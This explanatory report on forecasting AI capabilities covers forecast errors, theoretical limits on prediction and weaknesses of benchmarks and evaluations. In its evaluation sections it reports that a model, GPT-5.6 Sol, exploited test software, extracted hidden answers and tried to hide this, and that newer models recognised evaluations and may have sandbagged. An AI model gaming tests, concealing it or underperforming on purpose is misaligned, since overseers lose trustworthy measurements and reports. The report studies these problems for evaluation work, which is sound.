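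Others were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up had arrived five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario had overestimated progress on most other measures.

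A single event that Kokotajlo gave a 4 per cent chance would be weak evidence about his calibration, and it's uncertain whether the event happened. If the overall speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounted for the same share of it, then AI raised the pace to only 1.24 times its historical level, well below 1.7.

The surprise gave the forecasters good reason to change their forecasts. If AI already speeds up research this much, better AI should arrive sooner and speed it up further. In the November update, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

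Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another method kept only their simulations in which the speed-up from AI reached 1.7 times by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Adding the requirement of a 1.2 times speed-up in May moved the date later, because the speed-up in those simulations was growing more slowly than in most of the others. A weakness of this filtering is that the remaining simulations were unlikely under the model, which the new evidence had just called into question. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but say they could not reach strong conclusions.

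Others doubt that one study should move the dates so far. In his review of the new forecasts, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also says many of the changes reflect evidence that people should have considered months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

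Kokotajlo and Lifland had already considered an early date possible, so the change is smaller than it looks from the medians alone. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive before January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive before April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters can go wrong by extending the wrong trend, by doubting the right one, or by never asking the question.

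The early mathematics forecasts fit the first of these. In 2021, the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent, and little in its history pointed to 50 per cent within a year. Minerva reached that score partly through extra training on mathematical text and by choosing the most common answer from many attempts. To predict this, a forecaster would have had to anticipate how much such methods would help. Todd describes a related mistake in his own forecasts. He underestimated how quickly low scores would rise because he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

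Forecasters in 2025 had better information. When METR first published its time horizon chart that March, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months, but noted that the pace might have been every three to five months since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster estimate rested on only six data points. Todd says it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and reports that his forecasts became more accurate.

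The panel's answer on time horizons looks like the same compromise. METR put GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon at about 25 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about two hours by December 2026, and doubling every four months would bring it to almost seven. The panel's answer of 3.4 hours is between the two, closer to the slower trend. Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May was above what either trend implied for that date, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

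Doubting the faster trend was reasonable at first, and some people still expect it to fade. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't increase reinforcement learning compute as quickly once it makes up a sizable share of their total. If that happens, forecasters who adopted the faster trend late will go from underestimating progress to overestimating it.

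The surprise over METR's study came from a different mistake. Forecasters had no long public record of how much AI speeds up AI research, so they relied on models and judgement. Redwood Research had argued in late 2025 that AI could make engineering much faster without changing the overall pace of progress much at first. The AI Futures Project had shifted toward a similar view that December. If METR's estimate is right, both groups misjudged how AI assistance turns into faster progress, and studying benchmark trends more closely would not have corrected the error.

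This record shows almost nothing about developments that forecasters weren't asked to predict, because there are no forecasts to score. The Indian Express notes that autonomous AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, but none of the forecasts in Todd's comparison concerned such incidents, so even perfectly accurate forecasts would have given no warning of them.

The best-supported explanation for the benchmark misses of 2025 and 2026 is that forecasters doubted a trend that was already visible. The evidence for this comes mainly from Todd's account, the doubling times that Kokotajlo and Lifland later shortened, and the panel's compromise figure, so the explanation may not apply to every forecaster. Failure to identify the right trend explains more of the errors of 2021 and 2022, and probably the surprise of November 2026. We can't tell from the record how much people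 missed because they never asked about it.

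## Are some transitions unpredictable in principle?

Better data and methods might have prevented many of the forecasting errors of 2021 to 2026. But some philosophers and scientists argue that some limits on prediction would remain even with perfect data. Whether those limits apply to AI depends partly on what kind of emergence a trained network can show.

### Emergence before language models

The philosopher Karl Popper said that people had always treated unpredictability in principle as the main point of emergence. McKenzie (2025) quotes him in *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, but notes that writers use "unpredictable" to mean very different things, from "surprising" to "impossible to calculate".

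*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) made the best-known case for emergence in physics. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out from them how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, which is shaped like a pyramid and turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does this at a tenth of the rate, and a sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never does it. The same quantum laws apply to all three, but once molecules are large enough, it makes sense to ignore the flipping and treat their shape as fixed.

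Anderson also pointed to superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every law they needed. McKenzie adds that experimenters found most new states of matter before theorists predicted them. He lists a few exceptions, such as topological insulators, and notes that all the successful predictions started from simplified models instead of a full description of a particular material. This history shows that such predictions are difficult but not always impossible.

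Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave a more exact definition. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from a system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. Even a being that could calculate at enormous speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that this describes a limit on our knowledge, not a feature of the world. Bedau disagrees, because whether a shorter derivation exists is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. He still accepts that weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle.

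Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, describes a more radical kind of emergence. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if no one could deduce the truths about it from the lower-level truths, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case.

In a training run, the rules are the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and the external conditions include the initial parameters and the training text. Computers carry out every step, so anyone with this information and enough computing power could repeat the run and test the resulting model. A model's abilities therefore can't be strongly emergent. Chalmers lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour follows from low-level facts. If he is right about consciousness, nobody could deduce from a model's parameters whether it is conscious, but forecasting whether it will pass an exam or break into a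 computer doesn't require settling that. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that networks show "genuine" emergence, but it also describes a trained network with fixed parameters as deterministic, and says that predicting when an ability will appear is practically impossible.

Weak emergence is a much more plausible description of training. It still makes forecasting difficult, because a simulation may take as much compute as the run it is meant to predict.

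### Outcomes without a shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. The Game of Life, a simple program invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a good example. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three.

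In the Game of Life, a pattern of five living cells called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a single division shows that it will move 250,000 cells in a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders and debris. It settles down after 1,103 steps, which people know only because they ran the program. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, there is no other way to find out.

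If training a language model were irreducible in this way, a developer could learn exactly what the model would be able to do only by training it or by doing an equal amount of calculation. This would take a very large amount of calculation, but it would be possible. A developer could still test the model after training and before release.

Proofs of irreducibility are also rare. Bedau thought the evidence that the R pentomino is irreducible was strong, but he knew of no proof. So it would be a large assumption that training a language model is irreducible, let alone that all of its results are.

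The best reply to this argument is that forecasters seldom need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether they could predict 256 simple programs without tracking every detail. Each program updates a row of cells, each zero or one, using the cell's old value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks directly. They found one for 240 of the 256.

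Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into groups of three cells and recorded only whether each group was full, meaning all three cells were ones. A group is full three steps later only if it and both of its neighbours are full now. We can therefore predict that a stretch of ten full groups will lose one group from each end every three steps and disappear after 15 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do.

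But a simpler description may leave out what people want to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256 programs, Rule 110. The only easily predictable description they found for it tracks a five-cell pattern that the program never produces. This gives a perfect but useless forecast that the pattern will be absent.

*Prediction* (2010) makes the same point with the air in an office. The room contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. We can still predict the air pressure, because it depends on averages over many molecules.

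Training loss resembles the pressure in this example. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, which would have been impossible if every result of training were irreducible. An individual ability may behave more like the loss or more like the R pentomino. We can't determine which from the argument from irreducibility, so researchers have to find out by trying to predict the ability.

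### Undecidable properties and finite machines

A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this question for all programs.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) used this kind of result in *More Really is Different* to strengthen Anderson's argument. They studied the Ising lattice, a simplified model of a magnet in which each point on a grid has a spin of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. They asked whether someone who knew all of these interactions could work out the magnetisation, the share of spins that are 1, in the lattice's lowest-energy state.

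They designed small blocks of spins that act like parts of a computer. If the spins along one edge of a block are fixed as the input, the block's lowest-energy state gives the output of a logical operation along the opposite edge. Joined together, the blocks can represent any computation, with each new row carrying out the next step. An infinite lattice can therefore represent a computation that never ends.

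Gu and colleagues then added larger blocks that become all zeros or all ones depending on a single result in the computation. These blocks dominate the lattice, so its magnetisation depends on the computation's long-run behaviour. A method for calculating the magnetisation of every such lattice could be used to answer undecidable questions about computer programs, so no such method exists. Some lattices are still easy to solve.

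The proof needs an infinite lattice, while a neural network has finitely many parameters and trains for finitely many steps. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists consider finite systems computable. They reply that physicists can't understand real materials without ideas that apply only to infinite ones, such as phase transitions. This is a good reason to use infinite models to explain real magnets, but it doesn't make the magnetisation of a finite magnet undecidable.

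The same is true of a planned AI model. A program could train the model for a fixed number of steps, give it 1,000 exam questions with a limit on answer length, and count the correct answers. This program is certain to finish, so whether the model will score above 60 per cent is a decidable question, even if answering it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The properties that are undecidable for infinite lattices can be computed for finite ones, but computing them is hard. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the finite versions to NP-complete problems, for which every known method can take impractically long on large, difficult cases. But typical cases may be much easier than the hardest ones.

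Some writers, such as Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, draw a stronger conclusion. However, the halting problem concerns programs with no limit on their running time. It could matter for an AI agent with unlimited time and memory, because no general method could determine everything such agents might do. With a time limit, the question becomes decidable but can still be impossible to answer in practice. A model that distinguishes 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test.

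### Chance in a single run and in many

Copies of a model that differ only in their random seed can learn a skill at different times, or not at all. The effect of the seed is still predictable in principle, since a computer generates the "random" numbers by a fixed rule. But a training run can be extremely sensitive to small differences. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a 2021 experiment by Summers and Dinneen, in which changing one initial parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as replacing all the initial parameters. Computers that round numbers slightly differently could produce such small differences.

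When small differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather, better measurements improve forecasts very little. Suppose an error doubles every step. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 1 in about 33 steps, and an initial error of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 66, so measuring ten billion times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 33 steps.

However, two networks can differ in many parameters and still have similar abilities. Even when their abilities differ, a forecaster may be able to predict how often each result will occur. Bedau gives an example from the Game of Life. In general, the only way to tell whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider is to run it. But someone who runs many random patterns can measure the share that do and use it as the probability for the next one.

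Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the share of copies of a small language model that learned a skill rose smoothly with model size. If 24 of 80 copies learn a skill, the estimated probability is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For a frontier model, forecasters would have to extrapolate the probability from smaller models, and the extrapolation could be wrong.

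Even a correct probability leaves the result of a single run uncertain, unless the probability is close to zero or 100 per cent. It is more useful for predicting what the industry will achieve. If five developers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a model with a certain ability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. With ten developers it is 97 per cent. Developers use similar data and methods, so their results won't be fully independent, but a forecast for the industry will often be more certain than one for a single developer.

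### Popper's argument about future knowledge

These arguments assume that the forecaster knows how developers will train the model. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper gave a reason why this may be impossible. Human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, because someone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on discoveries.

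This applies to jumps that come from new training methods. A forecaster in 2020 could not have predicted exactly how developers would train the first successful reasoning models without knowing the method. More data about the models of 2020 would not have been enough, unless it led the forecaster to discover the method early.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the full content of a discovery, and a forecaster may need only a rough description. Even without knowing the method, someone could have expected developers to find a way to make models check their own reasoning. A forecaster can also name a goal, such as solving a certain class of mathematics problems, and estimate when some method will achieve it.

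Popper's argument also does not rule out predicting the rate of discoveries. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. If important new training methods arrived at random, on average once every three years, the chance of at least one in the next two years would be 1 − e^(−2/3), or 49 per cent.

Such estimates are uncertain because major discoveries are rare. Suppose a forecaster counts three in nine years. The average is one every three years, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every 15 years to about one a year. The chance of another major discovery in the next two years could then be anywhere from 13 to 86 per cent. The rate may also change as developers hire more researchers or use AI to do research, and people may disagree about which discoveries to count.

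Trends in benchmark scores partly avoid this problem, because they combine a few major discoveries with many small improvements. But a major discovery can still change the trend, as reasoning models did. Forecasters can therefore try to predict the rate of progress, but it may not stay regular. Predicting which new abilities an unknown method will bring is harder, because forecasters can't study how the method works or test it on small models.

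### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because it can change what developers do. They may slow down if they believe a dangerous ability is close. A prediction of rapid progress could attract investment and make progress faster. Popper called such influence the "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which a prophecy helps to bring about what it foretells.

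Suppose a dangerous ability has an 80 per cent chance of appearing within a year if nobody publishes a forecast. If developers slow down gradually as the published probability rises, a correct forecast can still exist. For example, if publishing a forecast of p per cent reduces the true chance to 80 − 0.5p per cent, a forecast of about 53 per cent will be correct.

An accurate public forecast can be impossible if developers respond to it abruptly. Suppose a transition has an 80 per cent chance of happening if developers carry on as usual and a 10 per cent chance if they pause, and they pause only when the forecast is above 50 per cent. Any forecast of 50 per cent or less would leave the chance at 80 per cent, and any higher forecast would cut it to 10 per cent, so no published forecast could be correct.

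There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose investors will fund a project only if forecasters give it at least a 50 per cent chance of success, and its true chance is 70 per cent with funding and 20 per cent without it. A published forecast of either 70 or 20 per cent would be correct. Technical evidence alone can't determine which number to publish, because whether the project gets funded depends on the forecast.

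Forecasters can avoid much of this by stating conditions. "80 per cent if nobody slows down" remains a reasonable forecast even if it persuades everyone to slow down. The AI Futures Project attached this kind of condition to its dates in November 2026. But if developers do slow down, no one will find out whether the forecast was right.

It also helps to predict the amount of compute at which an ability will appear instead of the date. A pause delays the next large training run, but it doesn't change what a model trained in the same way with that much compute could do. Developers could still change the result by altering the training data, for instance by removing material about hacking.

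### Which limits are absolute?

| Argument | What it establishes | Forecasts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Computational irreducibility | A possible cost: an exact answer may take as much calculation as training the model | Whether, when and how strongly a planned model will show an ability |
| Undecidability | A cost for finite systems; an impossibility only for general questions without limits on time or memory | Which abilities a system could ever show |
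| Chance in training | Uncertainty about a single run, though its probabilities may be predictable | Whether and when one model will learn a skill, and how well |
| Growth of knowledge | An impossibility, for the full content of a discovery nobody has made | Mainly which abilities a new method will bring; also when they will appear and how strong they will be |
| Responses to forecasts | An impossibility in some cases, for published forecasts without conditions | Mainly when an ability will appear, and whether it will appear by a given date |

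The two impossibilities that matter most for AI forecasting come from people's discoveries and decisions, not from anything inside a network. If a developer plans to train a larger model by a known method, none of these arguments proves either that its performance on a named task is unpredictable or that a practical way to predict it exists. For abilities that small models don't yet show, the best evidence of predictability is still the record of attempts to predict them, which have so far given only short warnings.

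## How incomplete is the record of what AI systems can do?

Forecasters extend trends in recorded test results and check their predictions against such results, so errors in the record carry over into the forecasts. A test can miss an ability because of the software used with the model, the time the model is given to run, or the choice of tasks. It can also overstate an ability, because a model that solves tidy problems may do much worse at ordinary work.

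### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored up to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and up to 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

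With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and shortened long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. The adapter helped at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
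|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has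 an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. But the 99.9 per cent score is better evidence of what Astra can do in these games, because it shows how well the model can perform with an achievable set-up. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in a test and how it would perform with the best set-up.

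Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain, but 55 points instead of 92.

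### Running time and repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard cyber tests, but has used up to 100 million in other experiments. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the institute thinks the lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. The institute expects higher limits to help recent models most. A model that needs 10 million tokens to complete an attack will fail every test of that attack under the lower limit.

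More running time doesn't always help, though. With the Standard harness, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 35.2 to 17.5 per cent when ARC Prize raised the reasoning effort from none to low. A tester who tried only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning made the model worse, even though its best score came at maximum effort.

A small number of attempts can also hide an ability. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. In May 2026, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. A model with a true success rate of 10 per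 cent would fail all ten attempts, and so appear unable to complete the range, 35 per cent of the time.

The newer checkpoint appeared about a month after the model's launch, so a record that lists one score for "Mythos Preview" can be out of date before the company releases a model with a new name.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

To measure how capable a model is, a tester needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. METR's test suite had few tasks left that the best models of 2026 couldn't do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more. With so few tasks, luck can change the score a great deal, since a model that solves such tasks half the time will solve at least four of the five in 19 per cent of tests.

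METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. This estimate alone couldn't show whether the speed-up was real, though later evidence from other measures made that more likely.

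Whether a suite is hard enough also depends on the success rate being measured. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. The model had reached the limit of the tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, but the tasks were still hard enough to measure it at 80 or 95 per cent. He is right that the 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to reliable performance. But very high success rates are difficult to measure, because mistakes in the test start to matter. If 2 per cent of the tasks have no acceptable solution, even a perfect model can't score above 98 per cent.

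*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite of tasks that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these tasks are much longer than earlier ones, and that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times are estimates. Measuring them is hard at this length, since timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 150 weeks of work. If the estimates were all twice the true times, the measured horizon would also be twice the true one.

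### Cheating and faulty questions

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more in METR's tests than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder. It exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

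If a model copies a hidden solution, no way of counting the attempt shows whether the model could have done the task without copying. Counting it as a success may overstate the model's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it. Breaking into the test environment is also an ability, but software benchmarks aren't designed to measure it.

A benchmark can understate or overstate a model's ability even when the model doesn't cheat. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from SWE-bench. Of the 138 problems audited, which models often failed to solve, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so a perfect programmer could score as low as 84 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training,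 which can raise their scores. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because one model may have memorised more answers than another.

### Models that outsiders can't test fairly

Public results also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 showed that such models can change the measured pace of progress. But Mother Jones notes that groups like METR get this access only at the companies' discretion. Anthropic says that six people from METR will be able to visit its offices and talk to its researchers much as its own employees can. This should improve the record for Anthropic, but not for other companies.

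Companies' own evidence can also be weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to them. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

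Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. When the newer models did slightly worse on some biological tests, he worried about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). A slightly lower score isn't enough to show sandbagging, since it could be ordinary variation. But testers need some reason to think a model was trying before they can treat a low score as evidence of inability.

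### Success on tests and success at work

The errors described so far, apart from cheating and memorised answers, mostly make models look weaker than they are. Results from real work suggest that benchmarks can also make models look stronger. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on tasks that staff gave to AI agents. He finds that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours (41 times Google's figure) and nine hours (33 times OpenAI's).

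These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's own report for October 2026, in which agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. But success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its own results, gives these values if it passes through OpenAI's two rates at the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale:

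| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 2.2 hours |
| 46% | 2.8 hours |
| 35% | 5.7 hours |

This rough calculation supports Naam's figure for OpenAI, although the close match is partly luck. The curve extends well below the two ranges it is based on, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 80 per cent threshold explains only part of the gap, because even at 50 per cent, 2.2 hours is far below the working week that press accounts of METR's new suite give for Astra. Google's figure is harder to check because the company published a chart for only one period.

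Part of the gap exists because the two measures time different people. METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, while a company's researchers already know their own code and may work up to ten times as fast. At the full factor of ten, a gap of 33 to 41 times would shrink to three to four times. Naam accepts that this explains some of the difference. His comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to research at these companies, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

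The company data also have problems. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in six hours of work has failed to do the task on its own, but it may still have saved most of the researcher's time. On the other hand, an assignment that looks complete may contain mistakes that take substantial work to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

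An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. They succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A company could therefore get a much longer or shorter horizon for the same model by changing which tasks it gives its agents.

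METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warned that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remained unclear. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the paper's list of differences between test tasks and real ones. A program could score every test task automatically, no task involved working with or against other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few had heavy penalties for a single mistake. Solving long, well-defined software problems is useful in itself, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. But the differences explain why a model could do well on METR's tasks and badly in an office.

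METR's new suite includes some tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated the best evaluation design, by Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas all models were clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving at them.

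Tests in other fields also rely on tidy questions. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* cites a review of more than 500 studies of AI in medicine. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5 per cent used real clinical data. In science, the best model of 2025 correctly answered 93 per cent of a set of graduate-level questions, but the best systems in the index scored below 20 per cent at reproducing published astrophysics research.

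The kind of error that matters more depends on how the model is used. A company that wants to replace an engineer needs reliable work, so a horizon at a 50 per cent success rate will mislead it. Someone trying to break into a network may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten will succeed. An 80 per cent horizon can therefore make a model with dangerous abilities look much safer than it is.

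### Why success on hard tasks says little about easy ones

Testers can't check every task, so they infer what a model can do from a sample. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can solve a difficult mathematics problem can almost certainly do simple sums. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call AI models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, they recommend measuring this unevenness directly.

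The AI Index reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only 50.1 per cent right, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. In another test, 42 of 53 models advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car had to be there to be washed. Each model answered only once, so the count doesn't show how often each would make the mistake.

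These examples are failures, but jaggedness also makes it harder to rule out abilities. If difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models, a model that fails a task people find easy may still succeed at one they find harder. A tester who sees a model fail a simple exercise therefore can't safely conclude that it is unable to carry out a complex attack.

### Estimating rare behaviour

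If a developer tests a model 300 times for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it, the true rate could still be close to 1 per cent, or about 10,000 cases in a million uses. At that rate, there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases in 300 trials, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 per cent. For n trials without a case, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials.

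This calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the rate they achieve could be far higher than the bound.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict a model's behaviour across more prompts than they tested. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful output, even if it is tiny. They then measure how the highest probability in a set of prompts rises as the set grows. In a made-up example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the output, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If this trend continued, a set of 10 million prompts would contain one with a 10 per cent chance.

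An ordinary test of 10,000 prompts would probably miss this risk, because the model would almost never produce the output. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than those they tested. But the method needs a named behaviour and a way to recognise it. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source and that the trend continues, so a new kind of attack could make the forecast far too low.

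### Searching for abilities nobody has tested

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) address the harder problem of finding abilities that nobody has named, using a method they call automated capability discovery. One AI model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for another model or for a copy of itself. The program tests that model on each task, scores the answers and keeps tasks that differ from earlier ones. The scientist model uses the growing collection to invent more. The researchers generated thousands of tasks and grouped them into dozens of areas of success and failure. In surveys, people mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

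This search finds surprises faster than a human team could, but it covers only tasks that the scientist model can generate and the program can score. METR found that models designed no useful evaluations, which suggests that this limit is serious, although METR wanted evaluations for its own research, a higher standard than finding something new.

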